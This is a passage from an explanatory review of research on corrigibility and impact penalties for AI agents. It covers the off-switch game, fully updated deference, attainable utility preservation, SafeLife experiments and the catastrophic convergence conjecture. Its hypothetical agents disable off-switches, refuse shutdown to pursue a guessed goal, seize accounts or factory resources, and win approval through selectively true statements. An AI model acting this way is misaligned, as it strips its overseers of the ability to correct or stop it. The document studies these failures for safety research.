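An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the human can get an expected value of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it does something else. But if the faulty robot can take a route where the switch isn't available, it will do so, and the expected value is negative again.

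The same mistake would remove the uncertain robot's reason to ask. If a programmer left out the minus sign in the purchasing example, the robot would think that taking the account was worth either 10 or 30, with an expected value of 14. It would still be uncertain which figure was right, but it would gain nothing by asking because it would take the account either way. Omitting the hypothesis that gaining power is harmful would have the same effect.

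Carey's example doesn't contradict the theorem about the off-switch game, because the theorem assumes the robot's beliefs are correct. He argues that an off switch is for cases where other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the programmers having got the robot's whole prior right. He would prefer it to depend on something smaller, such as one module that people can verify.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off. The AI concludes that blue paperclips are wrong but doesn't know which of the other two goals is right. Letting the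 programmers take over might be better than guessing, but refusing to shut down, finding out which goal is right and then pursuing it looks better still under all its hypotheses. If people want neither paperclips nor staples, the AI will end up certain of a wrong goal, and the programmers will no longer be able to correct it.

The off-switch paper acknowledges a version of this problem. In its model, the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. If the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

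Russell replied that the AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its prior ruled out all the better ones. If the prior left out the true goal but included one that gave people 99.9% of what they wanted, people would probably still do better than they could on their own. He also argued that continuing to observe is itself an action, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the AI should propose it and let people object.

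Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops looking for evidence when it expects that more evidence is not worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain. The AI can also foresee this and protect itself in advance. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would leave the AI's average goal far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main disagreement is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that nobody can correct.

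The purchasing example supports Yudkowsky's point about when an agent stops looking, since with a cost of 1 the robot stops asking at a 3.3% chance of harm. But Russell's reply is more convincing here than it is for a complete objective, because a question about one account is much narrower than a question about everything people value. Two hypotheses may be enough to cover the question about the account, and the owner can answer it directly.

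The uncertain robot has a reason to ask first only if it counts the harm from the moment it takes the account. If it thinks the harm begins only when it places orders the owner dislikes, it could take the account first and find out what she wants later, when she might not be able to get the account back.

### Deference as a separate term

If doubt is a fragile reason to ask, a designer might reward asking directly. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi combines such a reward with a version of the AUP penalty. His AI assistant plays the partially observable off-switch game and maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, listed here from largest weight to smallest.

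| Score | How the assistant earns or loses it |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | A penalty for the average absolute change in the auxiliary scores |
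| Task | The usefulness of the outcome to the human |

The low-impact penalty in the one-round version scores the states themselves, whereas ordinary AUP scores how well the assistant could pursue the auxiliary goals from those states.

Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy in one round always waits for approval when it can. It also keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids measured impact, and only then maximizes the task score. This holds whatever the human and the assistant each know, so the assistant in the file-deletion example would wait even when it had old code. It would also wait if it were certain the owner wanted it to have more power, even though the averaging robot would gain nothing from an answer in that case.

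The low-impact penalty could discourage such an assistant from taking the upgrade but wouldn't make it ask. Nayebi uses a separate score to get the assistant to ask. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* similarly separates shutdown from the task by requiring that people's preferences about shutdown and about outcomes be independent.

This doesn't prove that restraint and inquiry always need separate terms. The paper shows that no single reward can meet all its requirements across a class of environments where catastrophes earn positive reward and the agent can tamper with its own reward. Nayebi's five scores also add up to one number, and the assistant defers because one score rewards waiting and has a large enough weight.

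Rewarding deference directly has drawbacks. The assistant waits before every action, like the household robot with the mug, and gets as much reward for its hundredth question about the same account as for its first. Nayebi proves that an assistant can accept correction and still do more harm than good, for example if the human approves harmful actions. To show that his assistant is beneficial on average, he assumes that the human shuts it down whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown.

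The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker than the one for a single round. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. One of these margins is at most the weight on low impact, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent with such a low discount factor gives little weight to later rounds. The factory example has γ at 0.9, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

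Waiting for approval also doesn't limit how the assistant gets it. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent can make people less likely to use their veto without harming them, so a goal of protecting human welfare doesn't rule this out. Nayebi's truthfulness score penalizes false statements but not true statements chosen selectively. A robot asking for the purchasing account could truthfully tell the owner that parts would arrive sooner without mentioning that she could no longer cancel an order.

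## How the choice of auxiliary goals changes the result

A designer who uses AUP has to choose the auxiliary goals. Researchers have tried or proposed very different ones, from random numbers to the agent's own task.

For some actions, the choice of auxiliary goals hardly matters. Turner and colleagues proved in 2020 that if an agent can move between two states, in either direction, within k steps, then for any goal with rewards from 0 to 1, attainable utility in the two states differs by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and k at 2, this limit is 1.9, while a permanent change could make a difference of up to 10. A robot that moves a crate and can soon put it back gets a small penalty whatever the auxiliary goals are. The goals matter more for changes that are hard to undo and for gains in power that the agent could not already have made easily.

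### Random rewards

In the 2019 gridworlds, Turner and colleagues drew 30 goals with random rewards between 0 and 1 for each trial, but when they varied the number, five were enough. They took this as evidence that the attainable utilities of different goals rise and fall together. They argued that otherwise they would have needed to draw an enormous number of goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

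In the two-room building, a handful of auxiliary goals can be enough to register that the robot has locked itself in a room. Suppose a patient robot's auxiliary goals give independent random rewards to the hub, room A and room B. Locking itself in room A doesn't reduce the reward it can attain under goals that reward room A most, which is one goal in three. A single random goal would therefore fail to register the lock-in a third of the time, while five goals would all fail only once in 243 draws. None of the goals has to resemble what the owner wants.

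Random rewards work less well as auxiliary goals in large worlds. If a patient agent can reach 1,000 states, the highest of their rewards is 0.999 on average. If it loses access to half of them, the average only falls to 0.998, so its ability to pursue such goals barely changes. Doubling the agent's options would also make little difference. Turner and his co-authors stopped using random rewards in larger environments for a different reason. An agent would need far too much experience to learn how well it could pursue them.

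The discount factor γ also affects what random goals measure. When γ was low, attainable utility depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the agent received a substantial penalty just for moving. In the Options level, AUP worked best with γ at about 0.996, which gives weight to rewards hundreds of steps away.

Nobody proposes these goals as guesses at what a designer wants.

### Goals that reward reaching a state

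*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* uses goals that each give 1 point for reaching one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. The agent's attainable utility for a goal is γᴺ if it needs N steps to reach that state, and 0 if it can't reach it. The average over all goals therefore measures how many states the agent can still reach and how quickly. If half of 1,000 equally distant states become unreachable, this average falls by half, so these goals are far more sensitive to lost options than random rewards are.

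They are also somewhat more believable as guesses at what people will want. A person may later ask the agent to put flowers in a vase, which it can't do if it has broken the vase. The paper argues that simple goals like this cover many complex ones, because an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can also do a task that needs both. But a state includes the position of everything in the world, and few people care about all of it. Treating all states as equally likely goals also assumes the owner is as likely to want the vase in pieces behind the door as on the table with flowers in it.

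The experiments used four kinds of gridworld. Sushi is the level with the conveyor belt and the hungry human. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. Box resembles Options, but the agent can't reach its goal without pushing the box. In the fourth, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent has to collect coins without getting boxes stuck. The agents estimated the average attainable utility from 10 sampled goals. The table gives the number of unwanted effects per episode.

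| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Sokoban with two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to do future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is a special case with only one goal, returning to the starting state. In Box and Sokoban, the task makes this impossible because the agent can't put a collected coin back. Attainable utility for that goal falls to zero whatever the agent does, so the goal no longer discourages anything. With several sampled goals, some still depend on the boxes.

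The exact method ran out of memory in a larger Sokoban level with three coins. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the attainable utilities could handle that level, and it caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. But the network was less reliable than the exact method. In Box, the agent using the network caused 0.22 side effects per episode, while the agent using the exact method caused none.

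When the auxiliary goals are to reach particular states, the formula determines whether an agent is rewarded for gaining power, penalized for it, or neither. Suppose a robot is four steps from every room in a building, and a scooter would put each room one step away. The attainable utility for each room's goal would rise from 0.66 to 0.9. A future-task reward without a baseline would give the robot a reason to get the scooter. A baseline would limit the credit for each goal to what the robot could have achieved by doing nothing, so getting the scooter would add no reward. AUP would penalize the increase of 0.24.

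In a deterministic world, the version of the future-task method with the baseline gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability. The relative reachability agent disabled the off-switch in the 2019 experiments. None of the levels in the future-task experiments had an off-switch, so they didn't test for this behavior.

### One learned goal in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues moved from gridworlds with dozens of states to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. Cells on its large grid appear and die according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns reward for creating gray cells in marked areas in the "append" levels and for removing red cells in the "prune" levels. Green cells don't affect its reward. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked without the agent.

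The auxiliary goal came from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps to collect images of the game, and the autoencoder learned to compress each image into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, so nobody chose the goal for its content. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal. It then trained on its task with the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

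The comparison was with a plain agent that used the same learning algorithm and had no penalty.

| Level | AUP's side effects, as a share of the plain agent's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% of the plain agent's |
| append-still | 63% | lower |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about the same |
| append-still-easy | 28% | higher |

The append-still-easy result is the least independent test, because the researchers tuned their settings on that level. They also tested every agent in the same environments it was trained in. Agents with a simpler penalty for any change to the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in append-still and prune-still-easy, but earned less reward. In append-spawn, where new cells appear at random, agents with the simpler penalty usually earned no reward.

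The team also tried a cruder goal, a random projection, which multiplied each part of a shrunken image by a random weight between 0 and 1 and added up the results. In prune-still-easy this did no better than having no penalty, and in append-still it did slightly worse than the autoencoder's goal. In append-spawn it matched the autoencoder's reward but cut side effects by 48%, compared with the autoencoder's 61%. One sentence in the paper says the projection did "extremely poorly" in append-spawn, but this contradicts the figures in the same paragraph and the paper's later discussion.

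The autoencoder may have produced a more useful goal, as Turner and his co-authors suggest, but the comparison doesn't isolate the goal's effect. The appendix lists a λ of 0.001 for the projection, a hundredth of the final value for the autoencoder. The two rewards may also have had different scales, so the projection's weaker results could come from a weaker penalty.

In separate runs on append-still-easy, the researchers varied the number of auxiliary goals. More goals had reduced side effects in the 2019 gridworlds, so they were surprised when agents with four and eight goals did poorly. They suspected that destroying green patterns lowers attainable utility for most goals, which would explain why one goal was enough, but they could not explain why more goals made things worse.

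The setup may partly explain this result. As the paper describes it, these agents still used an autoencoder that produced only one number, and each auxiliary reward was that number or a positive multiple of it. Four or eight such rewards would be copies of one goal, each with its own learned estimate of attainable utility, so the result would not show whether a more varied set of goals helps. When the autoencoder produced more numbers, side effects generally increased, which the paper attributes to goals that were harder to learn.

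AUP's success in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal is strong evidence against treating its auxiliary goals as a sample of possible true objectives. An agent that took that goal as its only hypothesis about the true objective would be certain of an objective nobody wants. But one goal can still be enough to measure how much the agent's options have changed.

The levels mostly test for damage. The score counts disturbed green cells, and the levels have no other agents for the player to disempower and no off-switch to disable. Even a perfect score would not show whether the same auxiliary goal could keep an agent from gaining power.

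### Goals related to the task

In 2019, Turner and colleagues suggested another kind of auxiliary goal but did not test it. Designers could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean and then to make widgets. When they gave it a more ambitious task, they could use the earlier tasks as auxiliary goals, so that the agent would be penalized for breaking vases, making a mess or damaging equipment. Turner and colleagues speculated that a few such goals would be enough even if the agent could see only part of its environment.

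These goals are much more plausible guesses at what a factory owner wants, and the designers don't have to list every possible accident. But the set covers only what the earlier tasks involved. Gains in power also affect these goals much as they affect random ones, since better tools and a larger budget would help with vases, cleaning and widgets alike.

Overman and Bayati tested AUP with eight task-related auxiliary goals in a gridworld where an agent tries to reach a destination without harming animals. Each goal subtracts a point for every member of one species in the cell the agent enters. With λ fixed at 0.2, the AUP agent did harm on 22.5% of steps and earned a total reward of 62. A version that adjusted λ after every step did harm about as often, on 22.9% of steps, but earned 70. The fixed λ made the agent too cautious in winter, when few animals were about, and the agent once waited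 33 steps in a row.

This experiment compared ways of setting λ and gave both agents the same auxiliary goals, which covered exactly the harm that the researchers measured. AUP is meant to protect things that designers forgot to include, and the experiment can't show whether task-related goals do that.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply the original AUP penalty to a language-model agent. The closest is another experiment by Overman and Bayati, which replaced attainable utility with scores from other language models. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. Five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each possible action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The penalty compared each action's scores with those of the least unethical action available. The method raised λ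 after violations and lowered it otherwise, aiming for a chosen violation rate.

| Game | Violations without the penalty | With a 10% target | Reward without the penalty | With a 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero of Kendrickstone | 21.5% | 10.9% | 54.0 | 49.0 |
| Pendragon Rising | 30.0% | 8.2% | 435 | 332 |

These scores carry much more information about human values than random rewards do, but they rate the action itself, while AUP's Q* values depend on what the agent could do afterwards. Suppose a robot honestly and politely asks for the company's purchasing account. The overseers might give this the same scores as doing nothing, so the penalty would be close to zero even though the robot gains a lot of power. The experiment measured ethical violations, so it doesn't show how well the method limits power.

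*SysAdmin* (2026) tested language models for power-seeking, and an automated judge found it in 1.82% of cases overall. People reviewed 51 of the judge's positive verdicts and agreed with 40. Behavior this rare would make a penalty hard to evaluate, because 1,000 trials without the penalty would produce only about 18 cases to prevent.

Other work measures empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions influence what happens. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses it to evaluate agents without specifying goals, while *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) rewards agents for increasing a person's empowerment. A measure like this would spare designers from choosing auxiliary goals, but it could miss side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* points out that an agent could replace the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase and let the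 vase break. The agent's empowerment might stay the same, because it would have lost one option and kept another.

### Molecules, objects and human values

Choosing auxiliary goals at random still requires choosing how to describe the world. On the AXRP podcast, host Daniel Filan imagined a world with an atmosphere made of many particles. People might care about side effects on its temperature or pressure, but not about the position of each molecule. If the auxiliary goals assigned random rewards to arrangements of molecules, walking past a vase could matter as much as breaking it.

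Turner replied that he wouldn't want either kind of goal. He would choose goals that the agent could learn to pursue and that had the same format as the primary reward. That format might divide the world into objects. Filan suggested that the part of human values AUP needed was the kinds of things that goals should be about. Turner agreed for modest uses, such as a robot that should avoid breaking things. For an AI system powerful enough to take control from people, he thought the loss of power would matter far more than broken vases.

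Designers can use arbitrary auxiliary goals to measure an agent's general ability without having to describe human values, but these goals may fail to capture changes that matter a great deal to people and have little effect on the agent's other options. Goals that resemble human values are more likely to reflect such changes. But designers would have to know a good deal about those values to write such goals, and AUP was meant for cases where they can't.

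One option is to get the information from people as the need arises. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* suggests learning from human feedback which future tasks are likely. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes work by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which an agent learns a penalty for side effects directly from feedback. Such feedback would help with damage people have seen, but an agent would learn little from feedback on broken vases about whether its owner objects to it controlling the company's money.

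More realistic goals may also create little disagreement about power. Suppose the factory's designers choose ten plausible goals, including more widgets, cleaner floors and fewer injuries. Taking over the purchasing account would raise attainable utility by 5 for each of them. The designers then replace one with the goal that the owner keeps control of the account. Taking the account would lower attainable utility for that goal by 5. The average absolute change is still 5, so AUP's penalty stays the same. An agent that maximizes the average across the ten goals still takes the account, because its expected gain only falls from 5 to 4.

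The owner's objection would change that agent's decision only if the designers gave it a higher probability or a much larger loss. To choose the right numbers, they would need to know how likely the owner is to object and how strongly. Neither random goals nor a list of ordinary factory tasks provides this information.

### A reward for staying switched on

A designer who mainly worries about power could leave human values out of the auxiliary set. In 2020, Turner considered using a reward for staying switched on as the only auxiliary goal. He thought it would be a good proxy for power, because taking over the world or accumulating resources would help an agent stay on.

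Suppose there is a 10% chance at each step that somebody permanently switches off the factory robot. With γ at 0.9, the robot's attainable utility for staying on is about 5.3. This would rise to 10 if the robot hid where nobody could find it. A backup battery or a guard would also raise it if they made the robot harder to switch off.

However, the goal of staying on only captures power that affects the robot's survival. Nobody threatens to switch the robot off in the two-room building, so neither the upgrade nor locking itself in room A affects this goal. The goal is also a poor guess at what the owner wants, since she may want the robot on while it is useful, but not for its own sake. If the robot treated this goal as its only value hypothesis, it would be certain that it should resist being switched off. AUP uses the same goal to discourage that resistance, by penalizing gains in the robot's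 ability to stay on.

A capable agent might also gain power in ways that the chosen auxiliary goals fail to register.

### The agent's own reward

To address this last problem, Turner proposed using the agent's primary reward as its only auxiliary goal. He argued that an agent gains power to better achieve its own goal, so its ability to achieve that goal is what should be penalized. Any increase in its ability to earn the primary reward raises its attainable utility for that reward. Since the penalty can only reduce what the agent earns, this attainable utility is also an upper limit on what it can get from the penalized reward.

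He also changed the formula, so that the penalty became

λ · max( E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(s″)], 0 ) / ( V*(s) − Q*(s, no-op) )

Here s′ is the next state if the agent acts, s″ is the next state if it does nothing, and V* and Q* are for the primary reward. The formula leaves out the reward the agent collects immediately, so the agent isn't penalized for each point it earns doing its task. It also ignores losses of ability, because a mild plan may involve giving up some ability to earn reward. The denominator is what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step.

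Turner tried this version in the Correction gridworld. The agent disabled its off-switch only when λ was 0.125 or lower, while the model-free agent with random goals had done so at any λ up to 1.

The two-room building shows what changes when the primary reward replaces other auxiliary goals. Suppose the robot's task is to be in room A. The original AUP formula with λ = 1 gives the following penalties.

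| Auxiliary set | Entering room A | Installing the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Being in room A and being in room B | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Staying switched on | 0 | 0 |
| The robot's own task, being in room A | 0.9 | 8.1 |

The own-task penalty discourages the upgrade as strongly as the penalty with both rooms does. If λ is between about 0.82 and 10, the robot goes straight to room A without installing the upgrade. But the 0.9 comes entirely from reaching room A one step sooner, so the penalty doesn't include the loss of room B.

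Victoria Krakovna, who worked on relative reachability and future tasks, objected that this gives up one of the main reasons for using AUP. The primary reward is usually a poor approximation of what people want, which is why designers need a penalty. Random goals have a decent chance of covering outcomes that people care about, while the agent's own reward may ignore them completely. Krakovna expected the new version to do badly in SafeLife.

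She also argued that it puts the task in direct conflict with the penalty, so the agent might either do nothing or maximize its reward, depending on λ. Suppose the factory's press is broken. Repairing it is worth 10 to the robot, and seizing the neighboring factory is worth 100. Doing nothing is worth 0, because both opportunities disappear after one step. If the penalty is λ times the increase in attainable utility, repairing the press has a net value of 10(1 − λ), and seizing the factory has a net value of 100(1 − λ). The robot seizes the factory if λ is below 1 and does nothing if it is above 1. No value of λ makes it repair the press and stop there. Turner's denominator changes the λ at which the robot switches, but the net values of both plans still reach zero at the same λ.

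In the two-room building, by contrast, the robot could do its task without the upgrade, so a wide range of λ values was suitable. Krakovna's objection is strongest when even a modest way of doing the task requires a large gain in ability. She suggested testing this with an agent that could put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty should make the agent choose the first option, not switch between the other two as λ changes.

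Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, thought that auxiliary goals measured power well except in unusual circumstances, and that Turner's change lost most of this benefit. He also doubted that one can clearly separate pursuing a goal from becoming better able to achieve it. Nearly any plan involves doing something now to make more possible later. An agent allowed to collect only immediate reward may be too short-sighted to be useful.

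Turner answered that he meant his proposal to remove the incentive to gain power, which he conjectured was behind AI catastrophes, rather than to preserve human values directly. He agreed that it would do badly in SafeLife, where gaining power over others isn't the problem. To explain the distinction Shah questioned, he imagined telling a factory manager to make many paperclips this month but not to expand production or upgrade the machines. The manager could still plan ahead and prevent problems.

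Shah replied that this was clear only because the instruction named the forbidden actions. He was unsure whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours or buy better steel to reduce defects. Turner called these good questions but still thought the distinction had some merit. He acknowledged hearing good arguments that his equations didn't work as well as he had hoped. He thought they closed some loopholes, and that random goals or a different baseline might help with the rest.

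By the time of his 2021 AXRP interview, Turner leaned toward thinking there was no clean way to stop an agent from wanting power by adjusting what it maximizes. He still saw some chance that a measure of the agent's ability to pursue its main goal could work. Even if it did, he worried that competing companies would each allow their systems a little more impact than was safe.

He later added a more basic objection, that his 2020 proposal treats a reward function as though it specified an AI system's goals. In his view, rewards mainly determine how training changes the system, and the system may not end up pursuing them. If so, even a well-chosen auxiliary set would not guarantee that a system trained with the penalty would aim to avoid gaining power.

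## Whether preserving the agent's ability protects people's

AUP measures how well the agent could pursue whatever auxiliary goals the designer picks, but the designer cares about how well people can pursue their own goals. On AXRP, Filan raised this with Turner using the example of a broken vase. The owner can no longer show the vase on her table, so it seems more natural to measure her loss of ability than the robot's.

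Turner replied that the robot's ability is much easier to measure than people's, because designers know which actions the robot can take but would struggle to list a person's. He added that the robot's ability can serve as a proxy for people's if people can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing once corrected, because this limits how much people can have lost. The delayed specification game assumes both conditions.

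### The same presses in different hands

A factory has ten presses. The staff run eight of them and want to make as many widgets as possible today. A robot runs the other two, and its designers have mistakenly rewarded it for making bolts. A press makes one widget a day if the staff run it, and three widgets or three bolts if the robot does. The robot can take over six of the staff's presses, but only at the start of the day.

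| Widgets made today | Robot waits | Robot takes six presses |
|---|---|---|
| If the robot makes widgets | 14 | 26 |
| If the robot makes bolts | 8 | 2 |

The top row shows the robot's attainable utility for the staff's goal, assuming the robot pursues that goal while the staff carry on working. If the staff can redirect the robot immediately, they can attain the same utility themselves. If they can't, the bottom row shows what they can attain. In that case, the takeover raises the robot's attainable utility for their goal by 12 and lowers their own by 6.

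An agent that maximizes option value counts the takeover as a gain of 12. With the staff's goal as the only auxiliary goal, AUP penalizes the takeover as a change of 12, while a decrease-only penalty is zero. None of these numbers measures the staff's loss. AUP would also penalize the robot for tuning the staff's presses so that they could make 16 widgets instead of 8, even though this would harm nobody.

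The mismatch is worse if the robot is no faster than the staff. Its attainable utility for making widgets is then 10 whether or not it takes the presses, so AUP gives no penalty, even though the staff still lose six widgets. With making bolts as the goal, AUP would penalize the takeover, because the robot could make eight bolts instead of two. So an accurate guess at what people want can be a worse measure of the robot's power than a goal they don't have.

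In the original example, the takeover helps the staff if they are sure they can correct the robot straight away. But a robot that controls most of the presses may be harder to correct. If the robot waits and the staff can certainly redirect it, they get 14 widgets. After a takeover, they get 26 if they can still redirect it and 2 if they can't, so they are worse off on average if the chance of correction is below one half. They are also worse off if correction is certain but takes more than two-thirds of the day.

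### What has to keep the agent correctable

Filan suggested that AUP is more useful the more correctable an agent already is. Turner agreed that its use is "implicitly kind of predicated on" the agent being correctable, since an agent that nobody can correct will keep pursuing an imperfect goal indefinitely, even if modestly.

AUP provides only some of the correctability it needs. Turner thought AUP could help an agent accept shutdown but would do little to stop the agent from manipulating people, unless manipulation was a way to gain power. He would not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible (open to correction).

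In 2018, he considered building an inspection into the no-op. The agent would press a button asking its engineers to inspect its plan, then do nothing for a month or two. If they disliked the plan, they would shut the agent down, and its attainable utility would fall sharply. He later became more pessimistic about using AUP for such ambitious purposes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead uses a separate term for the off switch.

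In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) start from correction and use it to derive protections for people. They define a property called shutdown instructability and show that an agent with this property preserves people's autonomy and avoids harming its user. They also analyze non-obstruction, a condition Turner proposed. An AI system is non-obstructive if, for every goal in some chosen set, people are at least as able to achieve that goal when the system is switched on as when it is left off.

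Non-obstruction measures people's ability by what they would do in pursuit of each goal, rather than what a perfect planner could do in their place. Turner offers it as a way of thinking about the problem, because nobody can write down how people would act for every goal they might have.

Correction also doesn't help much if the robot's version of a goal differs from the person's. Two agents that each want to drink coffee nominally have the same goal, but they compete for the coffee. Turner mentioned that a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner, so its attainable utility for drinking coffee could be very high while she had none.

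### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

In an exchange with Krakovna, Turner wrote that because the agent is not us, it has to preserve our ability to do what we want, not only its own ability to do it. He treated SafeLife as a special case in which people can affect a game level only through the agent, and he called where that boundary lies a great question. Where people also act for themselves, his argument for penalizing power relies on a conjecture about why agents would harm them.

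Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2020) conjectured in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". A catastrophe here is an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. A goal is aligned if an agent that pursues it optimally, and cares enough about the future, does what people want.

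He bases the conjecture on two claims. First, people who keep control over the future can still achieve much of what they want. Second, an agent realistically has a reason to take that control only if doing so gives it more power to pursue its own goal. He imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, that each want as much power as possible. Most goals Ogre might have require resources, and Giant will keep Ogre from using them, so Ogre gains by taking power from Giant. Few agents want power for its own sake, but he argues that agents usually compete for the same resources.

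If the conjecture is right, designers could protect people by removing the agent's incentive to gain power. The agent would not need to know who those people are or what they value. In the factory, the robot takes the presses only because it can then make 24 bolts instead of 6. With a large enough penalty on this gain, the staff keep all eight presses, whatever they want to make with them.

In a project that Turner supervised, Jacob Stavrianos proved a related result for constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total. He defines a player's power as the most reward the player could expect given how the others play, averaged over the goals the player might have. If everyone is playing as well as possible against the others, their power adds up to that total, so any power one player gains is lost by the rest. If some players make mistakes, the sum is larger, as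 in a chess game between two beginners who may each have the power to beat the other.

This supports the conjecture for agents whose interests are completely opposed to people's. Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards can all have as much power as possible at once. The factory example falls between these cases, since the robot and the staff both want presses but the robot gains nothing if the staff fail to make widgets.

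Turner accepts that the conjecture has exceptions. An agent that best achieves its goal by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless, and an agent that wants to hurt people as an end in itself would not need power as a motive. He also sets aside the wider consequences of many parties deploying such systems.

In another of his examples, a psychologically traumatizing event leaves people unable to get what they want but doesn't affect anyone else, including AI systems. The agent's attainable utility would stay the same, so AUP wouldn't penalize the agent for causing the event. People would have to rely on the agent having no reason to traumatize them.

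Joe Collman, commenting on Turner's post, pointed out that the conjecture as worded is weaker than Turner needs. People teleported to the moon would tend to die from lack of oxygen, but it doesn't follow that they would survive if they had oxygen. Likewise, an agent with no incentive to seek power might still cause a catastrophe for another reason. Turner's argument requires the stronger claim that, unless the agent's goal is evil, an optimal policy is catastrophic only because of power-seeking.

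### A pandemic without a takeover

Krakovna was not convinced by the conjecture. She noted that a pandemic, an accidental nuclear war or extreme climate change could devastate humanity without anyone taking over the world. In her example, an AI system in a synthetic biology lab earns its reward by designing new viruses, and one of them accidentally escapes and kills most life on Earth. If the pandemic doesn't make the system any better at earning this reward, Turner's own-reward version of AUP would penalize it for reading biology textbooks but not for letting the virus escape.

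A broader auxiliary set might help. A system that depended on people for electricity and supplies would become less able to achieve many goals if those people died, and ordinary AUP penalizes that loss of ability. But this protection would weaken as the lab became more self-sufficient.

Turner had already acknowledged such cases in his post, with the example of an AI system that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war. He claimed only that catastrophic policies, when optimal, tend to be optimal because they gain the agent power. On this view, the escaped virus is an accident that the system's goal doesn't favor. This explanation works if the system can contain the virus without setting back its goal. If containment takes time away from designing viruses, an optimal agent will skip it, and the pandemic then follows from its goal without any gain in power.

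Turner also argued that a sufficiently smart system would avoid breaking vases because it would get into trouble, as long as people still had power over it. That incentive is much less reliable for preventing a pandemic, which could kill the people who would otherwise correct the system.

Shah questioned the link between the penalty and people's ability. Designers want a person to stay able to pursue her goal, but Turner's proposal penalizes the agent's ability to pursue a different goal. Shah saw that the two could be connected if the penalty kept the agent's power low, because an agent with little power would leave everyone else about as able to pursue their goals as they were without it. But he didn't believe the penalty would do this unless it was so strong that the agent did nothing.

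Turner still held that an agent could pursue a goal without becoming more able to pursue it. This answers Shah only if somebody finds better equations. It doesn't answer Krakovna, because the lab system could release the virus without becoming any more able to pursue its goal.

### Rewards based on other people's prospects

Designers can avoid relying on the conjecture by making the agent's reward depend on how people fare. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a probability distribution over value functions, which may belong to different people or represent different things one person might want. Each function estimates how much reward its owner can expect after the agent has finished. The agent's total reward is α₁ times its own reward, plus α₂, the "caring coefficient", times the discounted average of these estimates.

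The value functions reflect other people's abilities and habits, so unlike AUP's Q* values, they don't assume optimal behavior. In the basic version, other people act only after the agent has finished, which rules out an agent that keeps using its power over them. In another version, everyone acts at once, and the other people follow fixed policies.

The researchers tested the second version, with α₁ set to 1, in a gridworld inspired by Minecraft, where two agents each had to make a box in a factory but there was only one key. The second agent followed rules the researchers had written.

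| α₂ | What the caring agent does | Its reward | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The caring agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile even if the agent cares very little. In the version where the agents took turns, a very high coefficient led the first agent to make sacrifices at least as large as the losses they spared the next agent.

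The result also depends on how the agent combines other people's interests. In another example, several other agents want to play with a doll. If the agent maximizes their average prospects, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it considers the worst case, it leaves the doll closer to the farthest one. If it counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would hurt one of them. The choice among these value functions affects where the doll should be, but not whether the agent should have power.

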